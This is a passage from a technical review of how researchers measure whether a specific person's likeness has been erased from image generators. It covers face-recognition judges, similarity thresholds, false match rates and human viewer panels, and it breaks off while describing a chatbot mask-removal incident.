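Xiang and colleagues tested the removal of nudity more carefully. They set the rule for counting an image as explicit using 83 labelled images, with the generator of each image hidden. On those same images, the rule found 15 of the 19 explicit ones and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. They describe no equivalent procedure for faces.

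A fair check on faces would use viewers from outside the team who do not know the source of each image, including some who know the target's face well. They should see images from the altered generator, both those the classifier flagged and those it did not, mixed with portraits of the target from the original generator and portraits of invented strangers. The last two groups would show how often the viewers make mistakes.

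A second judge would also be useful because the detector helped Xiang and colleagues prepare their training data. They used it to locate Swift's face in the original pictures and to check that the replacement faces no longer registered as hers. The generator then learned to turn her face into those replacements. If viewers would recognise Swift in some replacements that the detector missed, the generator would learn to draw similar faces, and the final test would count them as successes.

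The check may have had little influence, because all 300 replacement faces passed it. But a different recogniser might reveal a weakness that affected both the training data and the test, which running the same detector again cannot do.

### The case for a common judge

The detector is free to download and needs no reference photographs. With the *MACE* names and templates, a researcher can test many erasure methods under the same conditions, as Farashah and colleagues did when they compared face rates. If each team used a private recogniser and its own celebrities, others could not repeat its tests.

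Das and colleagues also argue that the detector suits faces better than CLIP scores do, another common measure. CLIP is a neural network that produces comparable embeddings for pictures and text. A CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a phrase such as "Brad Pitt", and the researchers treat 0.25 or more as a sign that the person is present. They compared the two measures on AntiMirror, their own editing tool, which alters only the eyes, nose, lips and chin in a finished picture.

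For Brad Pitt, AntiMirror reduced the CLIP score only from 0.26 to 0.23, while the detector's accuracy fell from 97% to 0%. For Elon Musk, the CLIP score rose from 0.26 to 0.27, while the detector's accuracy fell from 99% to 3%. Das and colleagues explain that CLIP responds to the whole picture, including the person's usual clothes, so changing only the face has little effect. Their results for SDEdit, another editing method, fit this explanation. SDEdit redraws the entire picture, and it reduced the CLIP scores to 0.12 for Pitt and 0.17 for Musk.

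This is a good argument against CLIP scores for faces, but weaker evidence that the detector is accurate. Das and colleagues validated the detector by showing that it agreed with CLIP on reconstructed pictures that still contained the celebrity's face. The two measures disagree on faces that AntiMirror has altered, and the researchers did not ask independent viewers which was right. The choice of measure also determines whether their own tool counts as working, because it hardly works by CLIP scores.

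Results from different papers are not fully comparable even when the papers use the same judge. Lu and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues both ran the detector on 2,500 images of the retention group from the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.88%, while Farashah and colleagues report 89.8%. With so many images, different random seeds are unlikely to explain a gap of four percentage points. The teams may have used different software settings or counted faceless images differently. A reader should therefore compare each method with the unaltered generator in the same paper before comparing it with a method in another paper.

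## Similarity to photographs, and whether it agrees with human eyes

Comparing generated faces with reference photographs lets a tester check for people whom no celebrity classifier covers. A schoolteacher who wants to be removed from a portrait generator, for example, only has to supply some pictures. But the comparison produces a similarity score instead of a name, so the tester has to know what that score means for a generated face and whether human viewers would agree with it.

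### Turning photographs into a score

A tester with several photographs of the target person has to combine them somehow. Cancino Estrada and colleagues average the ArcFace embeddings of the photographs into a single embedding, the centroid, and compare each generated face with that. Averaging cancels out some of the effects of lighting and expression, but it also raises the scores. If *n* photographs have embeddings of length one and an average similarity of *r* to each other, the length of the centroid is

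√((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*).

A face's similarity to the centroid is its average similarity to the individual photographs divided by this length. For ten photographs with *r* = 0.6, the length is 0.8, so a face that averages 0.40 against the individual photographs scores 0.50 against the centroid. A threshold set using pairs of single photographs is therefore too low for centroid scores.

Identity Score Matching (ISM) is the average similarity to the centroid over all the images generated for one person. It should be low for the target person and high for everyone else. Because it is an average, it can hide leaks. If 5 of 25 images are excellent likenesses that score 0.78 and the other 20 score 0.19, the ISM is 0.31, which looks like successful erasure.

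Selective Removal and Keep (SRK) would expose this. The tester finds the nearest centroid to each image, which is closed-set identification, and computes

SRK = *Acc*ᵣ / (*Acc*ᵤ + 0.01).

*Acc*ᵤ is the share of the target person's images that are still nearest to the target, and *Acc*ᵣ is the share of other people's images still nearest to the right person. In the example, *Acc*ᵤ is 0.2, so SRK is at most 4.8. A perfect result is 100, and a generator that still draws everyone correctly gets 0.99. The scale is steep near the top. With 25 images of the target and perfect retention of other people, SRK is 100 if no image matches the target, 20 if one does, and 11 if two do.

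### What PIU achieved

PIU, the method that Cancino Estrada and colleagues developed, redirects the target person to an anchor. At each training step, a frozen copy of Arc2Face predicts the noise in a picture twice, once for the target's embedding and once for the anchor's. The altered copy then learns to respond to the target's embedding with

anchor prediction − *η* × (target prediction − anchor prediction).

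If *η* is 0, the altered generator only learns to draw the anchor. A larger *η* also pushes it away from the target. A second training term penalises any change in how the generator draws other people. Training adjusts only 4.29% of the generator's parameters, in the cross-attention layers that distinguish people best.

The researchers erased 50 people, each from a fresh copy of the original generator, with an average of 15 photographs per person. They also adapted three earlier methods to Arc2Face: SISS, which is designed to subtract the influence of the target's photographs; UCE; and WID, which uses a recogniser during training.

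| Method | ISM, target | ISM, other people | SRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

SISS and UCE both reduced the target's ISM by 0.19, but SRK barely changed, so nearly all the faces were still closer to the target than to anyone else. Reporting only the fall in average similarity could have made this look like partial erasure.

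PIU did much better and did little harm to other people. But its SRK is hard to interpret because, if the researchers averaged the score over the 50 people, very different outcomes would produce almost the same figure. The average would be 88.8 if seven people had one matching image each and the other 43 had none, and 88.1 if six people were still recognisable in every image and the other 44 in none.

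The researchers chose anchors whose similarity to the target was about 0.2, so a faithful portrait of the anchor should have an ISM of roughly 0.2 against the target, or a little less. PIU's images scored higher, at 0.31. Some of the target's likeness may remain, or the method may have failed on a few people who pull the average up. In a smaller experiment with ten people, training the generator only to draw the anchor (*η* = 0) left the target's ISM at 0.56. Setting *η* to 3 lowered it to 0.19, but the faces were of lower quality.

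### One recogniser in several roles

Arc2Face generates a person's face from an ArcFace embedding. The PIU experiment also used ArcFace to sort the photographs by person, determine which anchors were suitable, and score the results. An error in ArcFace could therefore affect several stages in the same direction without showing up in the score.

The researchers used a version of CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, that had no names attached. They linked photographs with an ArcFace similarity of at least 0.65, which divided 27,996 photographs into 9,683 groups, and treated each group as one person. Each photograph's similarity to its closest match clustered around 0.8 for the same person and 0.25 for different people, with a gap near 0.4. The 0.65 threshold is well above that gap, so it seldom puts two people in one group, but it can split one person between two groups.

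When the researchers tried anchors with a similarity of 0.4 or 0.5 to the target, some of the anchors turned out to be the target. If ArcFace doesn't recognise a man in the photographs where he has a beard, those photographs go into another group and don't affect his centroid. The training may even preserve the generator's ability to draw him with a beard, since it treats that group as someone else. The researchers inspected the groups and found them visually consistent. That check could reveal a stranger in a group, but it couldn't reveal that some of a person's photographs were missing.

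Scoring has a similar weakness because a recogniser may ignore scars, marks and tattoos that people can use to identify someone, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. If an eraser changes only the features that ArcFace responds to, the score will fall even if a distinctive scar remains. This is less of a problem with Arc2Face, which receives only the embedding as information about the person. However, its training data included CelebA-HQ, so it could have learned which scar goes with which embedding.

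To address the risk of circularity, Cancino Estrada and colleagues scored the images again with AdaFace, the second recogniser that Tok also used. PIU's ISM for the target was again 0.31, and its SRK was 92.64, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of ArcFace. But across all four methods, for targets and for other people, the two recognisers' ISM scores never differed by more than 0.02. Recognisers with such similar scores may also make the same mistakes. Their designs are related too, since both learn by forcing the embeddings of different people apart by a margin. Rescoring also doesn't change how the photographs were originally grouped.

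How much a second recogniser adds depends on how often it misses the same leaks as the first. If each misses 10% of leaks, both will miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but the full 10% when they miss the same ones. A tester can measure this overlap by running both recognisers on images known to show the target person and counting how often they fail on the same image.

*IREU* keeps erasure and scoring further apart. It alters the portrait generator FastComposer, which reads the input photograph through CLIP's image encoder. The method identifies which of the encoder's output numbers carry identity by swapping another face into the target's photograph and comparing the output before and after. It then trains the encoder to shift the 40% of numbers that changed most. A different network, CurricularFace, scores the results and plays no part in conditioning the generator.

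After one person was erased, the generated faces had an average similarity of 0.01 to the photograph used for the erasure and 0.15 to other photographs of the same person. The average for people who were not erased was 0.55. The 0.15 matters more to the erased person, because a stranger trying to misuse their face will probably have a different photograph.

### When the reference is itself a generated picture

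Shivam and colleagues also used ArcFace to score Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator that is not conditioned on ArcFace. But they compared the altered generator's faces with faces from the unaltered generator, not with photographs. Their measure, FaceAWUS, is the average change in the target's face minus the average change in the faces of four related people, where change is 1 minus the similarity score. A high value means that the target changed a lot and the others changed little.

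Their method scored 0.636 on FaceAWUS, and UCE was second with 0.543. On a version of the measure based on CLIP, Concept Steerers was second, with 0.279 against 0.296 for their method. But Concept Steerers scored −0.077 on FaceAWUS, which means that the related people's faces changed more than the target's. The researchers had set its strength to get the best CLIP result, so it might have done better on faces at another setting. Even so, a reader who saw only the CLIP scores would have thought the two methods almost equally good at sparing other people.

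Measuring how much a face changed doesn't show whether it still looks like the person. If the unaltered generator draws someone badly, the altered one could draw a better likeness and still score well because the face changed. Shivam and colleagues compared the unaltered generator's pictures of each target across three prompts and found similarities from about 0.15 to 0.66. The average similarity between faces drawn before and after erasure was 0.160. So the unaltered generator's pictures of the least consistent target differed from each other about as much as an erased face differs, on average, from the original. Comparing the pictures with photographs would show whether any of them looked like the person.

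Images of related people, such as Neymar and Luka Modrić for Lionel Messi, kept an average similarity of 0.760 to those generated before the erasure, but this is weak evidence about how erasure affects lookalikes.

### Whether scores mean the same on generated faces

Developers train recognisers mainly on photographs, and error rates measured on photographs may not hold for generated faces. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) compared recognisers' performance on the two. They used software to render 200,000 pictures of 8,000 invented people and tested recognisers on "lineups". Each lineup contained another picture of the person being identified and pictures of the five people the recogniser rated most similar.

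ArcFace chose the right person in 95.6% of lineups of rendered faces, but only 82.7% of lineups of real photographs. An older recogniser, FaceNet, scored 75.5% and 73.1%. Norman and colleagues suggest that ArcFace does better on clean images because its developers removed noisy ones from the training data. If so, it may detect leaks in clean generated portraits more reliably than its score on photographs suggests.

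ArcFace's accuracy fell to 88.4% when the rendered person wore dark glasses or a mask, turned their head and stood in low light. Blur, noise and compression also affected rendered faces and photographs differently, so Norman and colleagues had to build a conversion table to match the amounts of damage that caused the same loss of accuracy in each. Their pictures came partly from conventional computer graphics, and an erasure method can damage a face in other ways, such as blending two people's features.

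The PIU experiments give more direct evidence about this kind of damage. At its strongest setting, SISS reduced the ISM of five targets to 0.326, almost as low as PIU did. But its SRK was only 1.6, which means about 61% of the images were still nearest to the target, assuming the generator still drew everyone else correctly. The pictures had also deteriorated badly. eDifFIQA, which measures how usable a face is for recognition, fell from 0.763 to 0.434, whereas PIU kept it at 0.75. The damage had apparently made the faces less similar to everybody without making them resemble somebody else. A tester who counted only scores above 0.5 as matches could have mistaken this for erasure.

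Undetected faces are another problem. Shivam and colleagues detected no face in 20.8% of the target images, compared with 3.4% for related people, so their average of 0.160 covers only the 38 target faces they detected.

To correct for damage to image quality, a tester can degrade the unaltered generator's portraits of the target until their quality matches that of the altered generator's images, then count how many the recogniser still matches. The same control works for sketches and paintings. If the recogniser matches only half of the unaltered generator's sketches of someone, a low match rate for sketches after erasure is weak evidence that the person has been erased.

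### Recognisable to whom

People ask to be removed because someone might see a generated picture and think it shows them. That viewer could be a friend, a stranger who has looked up their photograph, or an investigator. Some viewers are better than others at recognizing the person, so an image can be a leak for one but not another.

Friends and family are probably the hardest to satisfy, because people recognise familiar faces more easily than unfamiliar ones. They may also fail to notice that a picture is generated. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), participants could not distinguish AI images of familiar faces from real photographs.

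People who don't know the person pictured are much less reliable at comparing two photographs. Edakoth and colleagues asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs of passport-style photographs each. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial recogniser would wrongly match at common security settings, and three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers said "same person" for about 8.5% of the false matches that occur at the loosest settings and 21% of those that remain at the strictest. They correctly said "same person" for only 67% of the pairs that showed one person.

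The last figure matters for erasure. Suppose a recogniser flags 200 images from an altered generator, of which 100 are leaks and 100 are lookalikes as close as the hardest pairs. A single reviewer with these error rates would keep 67 leaks and 21 lookalikes. Review would remove most of the false alarms but also discard a third of the leaks, and the developer would report 88 leaks instead of 100.

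The volunteers may have been too ready to say "different", since three quarters of their pairs showed different people. Edakoth and colleagues also counted "not sure" as "different", and chose the same-person pairs with the recognisers' lowest similarity scores. But all the photographs were sharp, well lit and taken from the front, which made them easier to judge than a distorted portrait. People could do better or worse on generated faces. In a memory experiment reported in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), people recognised AI-generated faces more accurately than real ones.

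The choice of recogniser also affects how well human reviewers perform. Edakoth and colleagues used four commercial recognisers of similar accuracy, but the lookalikes that one confused were clearly harder for people to tell apart than those that another confused. On the hardest pairs, people's sensitivity was 1.06 for the first recogniser and 1.44 for the second, where 0 is guessing and higher values mean people are better at distinguishing pairs of the same person from pairs of lookalikes. Human review is therefore a better safeguard behind some recognisers than others, and the usual accuracy figures do not show which.

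Trained facial examiners, and "super-recognisers" with unusual natural ability, are better than most people at judging unfamiliar faces. Edakoth and colleagues tested neither group, but expect that trained examiners would catch more false matches than their volunteers did. Examiners learn to compare features one at a time instead of relying on an overall impression. This method may not suit generated faces, because a generator can get the shape of an ear wrong in a portrait that any friend would recognise, and an examiner might then conclude that it shows someone else. Examiners are a good choice for deciding whether two photographs show the same person, but the harm from a generated picture often depends on the overall impression it gives.

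Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, could judge thousands of images cheaply. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) compared open models with specialised recognisers on six standard sets of photographs. The language models picked up useful cues but were less accurate where the task demanded high precision. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. A language model could also identify someone from a stage costume or a familiar setting, as CLIP does, so a tester should check whether it still names the target when another person's face replaces the target's in the same scene.

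### What human panels have found in erasure research

*IREU* includes one of the few human tests of whether a person has been erased. It showed 54 participants 12 pairs of images from before and after erasure and asked whether each pair showed the same person. It compared its method with the earlier method BIA and with a simple baseline that shifts all of the encoder's output numbers.

| Method | People erased | Similarity to input photograph | Similarity to image before erasure | Participants' "same person" answers |
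|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 27.92% |
| Baseline | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8.33% |
| *IREU* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 6.95% |
| BIA | 5 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 59.03% |
| Baseline | 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 11.81% |
| *IREU* | 5 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 12.50% |

Because participants compared images from before and after erasure, the fairest comparison for their answers is the similarity between those images. BIA has both the highest similarity scores and the most "same person" answers. But participants' answers were nearly the same for scores of 0.03 and 0.21, so differences between low similarity scores may mean little to viewers.

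Similarity to the input photograph would have been misleading here. With five people erased, BIA scored only 0.15 on that measure, yet the participants said "same person" 59% of the time. This may be partly because the images before and after erasure came from the same prompt and could share clothes, pose and background. The original generator may also have drawn a poor likeness of the person in the photograph.

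The lower percentages are hard to interpret without a control. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people mistook even the easier lookalikes for the same person 8.5% of the time. A result of 7% could therefore mean that no likeness remains, or that a few images leak. Pairs of unrelated people in matching scenes would have shown which. The number of pairs is also a bigger limitation than the number of participants, because with 12 pairs, one badly erased face can raise the result by up to eight percentage points.

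Other papers use human panels, but not to judge the erasure of people. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) erased 50 celebrities from a recent generator and measured the result with a classifier based on CLIP. Its 30 human participants rated only the removal of objects, art styles and abstract concepts.

### Who should decide

The argument for human judges is that recognition by people causes the harm. If a woman's colleagues recognise her in a degrading picture, she is harmed even if a face recogniser gives it a similarity score of only 0.2. *AlignFace* (2026) warns that an accurate recogniser can understate privacy risks because it may tell apart two faces that people find alike. On this view, a recogniser is a cheaper substitute for asking people, and it is wrong wherever it disagrees with them.

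But human opinion varies with the viewer and with the question. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) compared two ways to make professional portraits. Participants more often accepted DreamBooth's pictures as the same person, but when the source photographs were good, slightly more of them preferred the polished look of InstantID's. A panel that rates "quality" or "success" may therefore be judging something other than identity. Edakoth and colleagues also hid the recognisers' decisions from their volunteers, because earlier studies had found that such information sways people. Telling a panel that a developer has removed Taylor Swift from a generator could likewise make them look for her or persuade them that she is gone. Panels are also limited in scale, since a recogniser can score tens of thousands of images in an afternoon and no panel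 can look at that many.

These objections are mostly about how testers question people, and a different question avoids some of them. *AlignFace* collected 9,360 judgements from 78 participants, who chose which of two faces was more similar to a third, and used them to train a similarity measure that follows human perception. A forced choice would suit erasure tests well because it doesn't depend on how cautious a viewer is about saying "same person". A tester could show viewers a photograph of the target beside two generated portraits, one from the altered generator and one of a comparable invented stranger, and ask which looks more like the photograph. If viewers choose the altered generator's portrait about half the time, they see no more likeness to the target in it than in the stranger's. If they choose it 80% of the time, some likeness remains, whatever the recogniser's score. Repeating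 this for portraits with different similarity scores would show how low a score has to be before people stop noticing the resemblance.

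## Where to set the line between a match and a non-match

An erasure test needs a threshold similarity score to separate matches from non-matches, and the choice of threshold can change the result as much as the erasure method does. In the usual procedure, which comes from security engineering, the tester decides how often the recogniser may mistake one person for another, then sets the threshold at the score that gives this false match rate.

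### From a false match rate to a threshold

The tester scores many pairs of photographs of different people, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the score where the permitted share of false matches is reached. In an August 2026 experiment, Tok allowed a false-match rate of 1% and set the threshold at 0.1465, the 238th highest of 23,856 scores.

Suppose an altered generator produces 100 images, and ten of them are leaks with scores of 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.63. A threshold of 0.15 catches all ten, 0.30 catches seven, and 0.45 catches three. The developer can therefore report a leak rate of 10%, 7% or 3% for the same images. Raising the threshold also removes chance resemblances, but the final percentage doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing them and how much came from missing real leaks. A tester should therefore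 fix the threshold before scoring any results, as Tok did.

Thresholds also don't transfer between recognisers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that threshold values depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version, and that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 recogniser gave them a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than 5 in 10 million pairs of strangers score that high. A 2014 recogniser gave them a higher score, 0.562, but did not match them, because about 1 in 500 pairs of strangers score that high on that recogniser.

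### Phones, borders and police searches

Access control needs a very low false match rate. Apple puts Face ID's rate at about one in a million, and NIST tests recognisers at similar settings. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a vendor's summary of the NIST results as of 19 October 2026, covers 451 developers with one recogniser each. The last two columns give the share of same-person comparisons that the recogniser missed.

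| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best recogniser | Median recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and self-service kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

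With good photographs, the best recognisers miss almost no true matches even at a strict threshold. With kiosk photographs, which are taken unsupervised by a machine and often cut off part of the face, even the best recogniser misses 3.34% of true matches at a threshold ten times looser than the strictest here. An erasure method can damage a face in ways that no camera does, so a tester can't assume that a strict threshold will miss few true matches.

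Police looking for a suspect after a crime often use no threshold. The recogniser ranks the photographs in a database by similarity, and a person reviews the top of the list. According to the Home Office, specially trained operators in all police forces run these searches. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), which tested the system that UK police use, describes two settings, the number of candidates to return and the minimum score for a candidate. Investigators care a great deal about missed matches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

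Without a threshold, a search that ranks candidates always returns somebody in first place. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson describe searching a collection of 12 million mugshots that also contained a picture of Mei Ngan, one of the presenters. When they searched with a photograph of her sister, ten recognisers ranked Ngan first, all with weak scores. A reviewer or a threshold has to reject such candidates.

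Live facial recognition in a crowd again needs a threshold, because officers cannot review everyone who walks past. London's Metropolitan Police used NEC's NeoFace software at 0.6, which ID Tech Wire identifies as its default setting. In a 2023 test, Computer Weekly reported, this setting falsely matched about 1 person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, or roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons, since the software compares each passer-by with every face on the list. The testers saw one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64, while Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56. The default was defensible because testers had measured its false matches with this software and a watchlist of this size. Someone who copied 0.6 into an erasure test that uses ArcFace would have no such measurement.

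In an erasure test, as in a search for a suspect but unlike in a phone lock, a missed match is a more serious error than a false one. A loose threshold followed by human review is therefore a better fit. A false match rate of 1% is very loose by the standards of access control, so Tok's choice was cautious in this respect.

### Thirty targets and four ways to replace them

Tok examined whether it matters whose face replaces the target person's. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, and covered 5,956 people with at least 15 usable images each. Tok measured each person's average distance to the three people most similar to them, then took 30 people from the hardest 0.5%, those with the smallest average distances.

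Tok compared four policies for choosing the replacement from those three neighbours: the most similar, the middle one, the least similar, or one at random. For each person and policy, Tok trained an adapter with 8,192 adjustable numbers to shift the target's embedding towards the replacement's average embedding. The training also penalised changes to other people's embeddings. Tok attempted 720 images under each policy.

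An image counted as a match only if it passed both the threshold and the nearest-face test, which compared the image against a gallery of seven people: the target, the three candidates and three people picked at random.

| Replacement | Average similarity to target | Images matching the target | Images nearest to the replacement | Photographs with a leak in eight seeds | Targets with no matches |
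|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.87 | 51.9% | 48.0% | 66.7% | 9 of 30 |
| Random | 0.55 | 25.8% | 74.1% | 31.1% | 20 of 30 |
| Middle | 0.34 | 2.6% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 28 of 30 |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The eight-seed measure is the chance that a user who tries one photograph with eight seeds gets at least one match. If each image had an independent 51.9% chance of matching, nearly every photograph (99.7%) would produce at least one match. The actual figure was 66.7%, so the matches must be concentrated in certain people and photographs. This is clearer under the middle policy, where 2.6% of images matched on average but all the matches came from two people. The erasure had failed for those two, since about 40% of their images matched and all three photographs of each person produced at least one match.

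The less similar replacements worked without ruining the pictures. In the best condition, 710 of 720 attempts produced a detectable face, and the recogniser placed all 710 nearest to the replacement. Tok also searched a gallery of all 5,964 eligible people, including eight left out of the main experiment because another challenge used them. None of the target's images matched an unrelated person under any policy.

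The share of other people's images that still matched the right person stayed between 88.7% and 88.9% under all four policies. The replacement's own portraits seemed to match more often when the replacement looked less like the target. Only 53.9% matched when the replacement was the most similar candidate, against 94.3% when it was the least similar. Tok treats the low figure as another drawback of choosing a close replacement, but these figures describe different people, because each policy chooses a different replacement. The figures for the most similar, middle and least similar candidates average 80.1%, almost exactly what Tok reports for the three candidates together under every policy. The most similar candidate therefore probably matched only about half the time whichever replacement the adapter used, because the recogniser could not reliably separate that person from the target.

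With AdaFace, using its own threshold for a 1% false match rate, the four match rates were 49.5%, 22.9%, 1.9% and 0%. Across the 120 combinations of person and policy, the two recognisers' match rates correlated at 0.94 and differed by 4.6 percentage points on average. The trend is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of ArcFace.

### Whether the closest lookalikes are other people at all

A similarity of 0.87 is very high for two different people. For a typical person in Tok's pool, the three nearest neighbours have an average similarity of about 0.27. The middle and least similar candidates, at 0.34 and 0.29, are only slightly closer. These 30 people are in the hardest 0.5% mostly because each has one neighbour who looks almost identical.

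Grother lists two causes of very high scores between supposedly different people: twins and siblings, and labelling errors that list one person under two identities. Some of the anchors tried for PIU turned out to be the target, even though their similarity was only 0.4 or 0.5. Tok describes no check for duplicate identities. If some of the closest lookalikes are the target under another label, the adapter was redirecting those people to themselves, and we would expect a nearly even split, about like the 51.9% and 48.0% reported. AdaFace could not expose the error because it used the same labels, so someone would have to look at the 30 pairs.

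Even without duplicates, Tok's experiment gives no reason to think that PIU's anchors were too close to the target. It shows that redirection to a near-double fails, and Tok presents this as a warning about choosing a nearby face as the replacement, which is how PIU chooses its anchors. But PIU's anchors had a similarity of about 0.2 to the target, lower than the average for Tok's least similar candidates.

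### One set of images, two verdicts

In Tok's best condition, the median similarity to the target was 0.23, above the threshold, although no image counted as a match. The table shows the results each part of the match rule would give on its own.

| Rule | Most similar replacement | Least similar replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | At least half match, probably nearly all | At least half match |
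| Nearest of seven alone | About 52% match | 0% match |
| Both together | 51.9% match | 0% match |

The combined rule gives practically the same answer as the nearest-face rule in both conditions, so the threshold, which was calibrated on 23,856 pairs, hardly affected the main result. Tok acknowledges the general risk that a target can avoid being the nearest match in the gallery while its similarity stays above the threshold.

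The threshold alone would be no more reliable. The replacement people in the best condition had an average similarity of 0.29 to the targets, so even real photographs of the replacements would often pass the threshold. A median of 0.23 is therefore about what successful redirection should produce.

The scores are also slightly inflated, because Tok took a threshold set using pairs of single photographs and applied it to comparisons with an average of three photographs. If those three have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other, the equivalent threshold is at most about 0.17. The median score of 0.23 would still count as a match.

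The nearest-face rule has the opposite fault when the replacement looks very similar to the target. It counts 48% of the images as successes because they are slightly closer to somebody else. But the median similarity to the target here was 0.74, and a friend of the target would probably recognise most of the faces, including those the rule counts as successes. The failure rate as judged by a viewer could be close to 100%.

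The nearest-face rule also requires the replacement face to be in the gallery. Tok recommends that real systems redirect to invented faces or to people who have consented. An invented face may not be in the gallery, in which case the rule would match the generated image to the nearest person who is. That person could easily be the target, even if nothing of the target's likeness survived.

A better check is to score real photographs of the replacement against the target's reference photographs and compare the results with those for the generated images. If both sets pass the threshold equally often, the generated images resemble the target no more than the replacement's own face does. If the generated images pass more often, some of the target's likeness has probably survived. For an invented replacement, the tester can use portraits generated directly from the replacement's embedding. When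 the replacement is a near-double, equal pass rates don't help the target, because viewers would still think they were seeing the target.

### Why strangers make a poor calibration set

A false match rate applies only to the kind of pairs it was measured on. If a tester draws pairs at random from a collection that is half women and half men, about half of the pairs contain one of each, and recognisers rarely confuse them. Suppose 238 of 23,856 pairs are false matches, a rate of 1%, and none of them is a mixed pair. All 238 then come from the 11,928 same-sex pairs, so the rate among those pairs is 2%. NIST therefore says that testers should measure false match rates on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Even then, one threshold can give different error rates in different groups.

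Matching on these characteristics doesn't solve the problem of lookalikes, who are much more alike than two typical people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Relatives are the extreme case. Grother (2025), in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, shows two leading recognisers each mistaking a pair of twins, and a pair of sisters, for one person. In all four comparisons, fewer than 5 in 10 million pairs of strangers would have scored as high. Grother also points out that the chance of a false match is higher than Apple's figure of one in a million for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so a service with thousands of removal requests should expect a few dozen from people with an identical twin.

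Calibrating on lookalikes instead, by raising the threshold until they no longer match, would require a threshold near 0.9 for Tok's targets. Few genuine pictures of the target would reach it, so nearly every leak would count as a successful erasure. No threshold can separate two people whose pictures score as high against each other as against other pictures of the same person.

Some faces resemble many others, and a threshold set from random pairs of strangers does not account for that. One way to improve on it is to calibrate for the target, by comparing the target's reference photographs with pictures of several thousand other people of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity. The tester should leave known relatives and close lookalikes out of this set, score them separately and report the results, since they show how high a picture of someone else can score.

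### What 23,856 pairs can establish

At a false match rate of 1%, Tok's threshold is based on 238 pairs, enough for a reasonably stable estimate. The same data could not be used to set a threshold for a rate of one in a million, because only 0.024 false matches would be expected among 23,856 pairs. The threshold would have to be above the highest score in the set, and there would be no way to tell from the data how far above.

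Finding no false matches at some higher threshold would not show that the threshold achieves the intended rate either. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, twenty times the intended one, the chance of seeing no false matches among 23,856 independent pairs would still be about 62%. A tester who wants to base the threshold on even ten false matches needs about ten million pairs.

One photograph of each of Tok's 5,964 eligible people gives about 17.8 million pairs, of which about 18 should match at a rate of one in a million. But these pairs are not independent, since each person appears in 5,963 of them, and one face that resembles many others could account for most of the matches. Labelling errors also matter much more at this rate. If 20 people appear under two names, their 20 pairs will completely determine a threshold set by the top 18 scores, but will barely affect one set by the top 178,000.

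The alternative is to fit a curve to the scores and extend it beyond the data. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, did this with pairs of people of the same sex and race. The scores had a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If they follow a bell curve, the threshold for a chosen rate is

threshold = 0.04 + *z* × 0.08,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves the chosen share of the curve to the right. For 1%, *z* is 2.33 and the threshold is about 0.23. For one in a million, *z* is 4.75 and the threshold is about 0.42. The 1% figure rests on data, because the 400 faces in the set allow several thousand pairs. The one-in-a-million figure rests on the assumption that the bell curve still holds far beyond the scores that those pairs could show. Siblings and lookalikes make high scores more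 common than a bell curve predicts, so the real false match rate at 0.42 may be well above one in a million.

Their 1% threshold is also higher than Tok's 0.1465. Matching the pairs by sex and race would raise the threshold, but the two studies also used different photographs and may have used different versions of ArcFace. With a threshold of 0.23, about half the images in Tok's best condition would have passed. With their 1-in-1,000 threshold of about 0.29, fewer than half would have.

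### Half-invented faces at five thresholds

Cooper and Farid were studying a different problem, but their results show how changing the threshold affects faces that only partly resemble someone. In January 2026, people online used the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of a US immigration agent who had shot a civilian in Minnesota. A reverse image search of the result led them to Steve Grove, a newspaper publisher who was not involved in the shooting.

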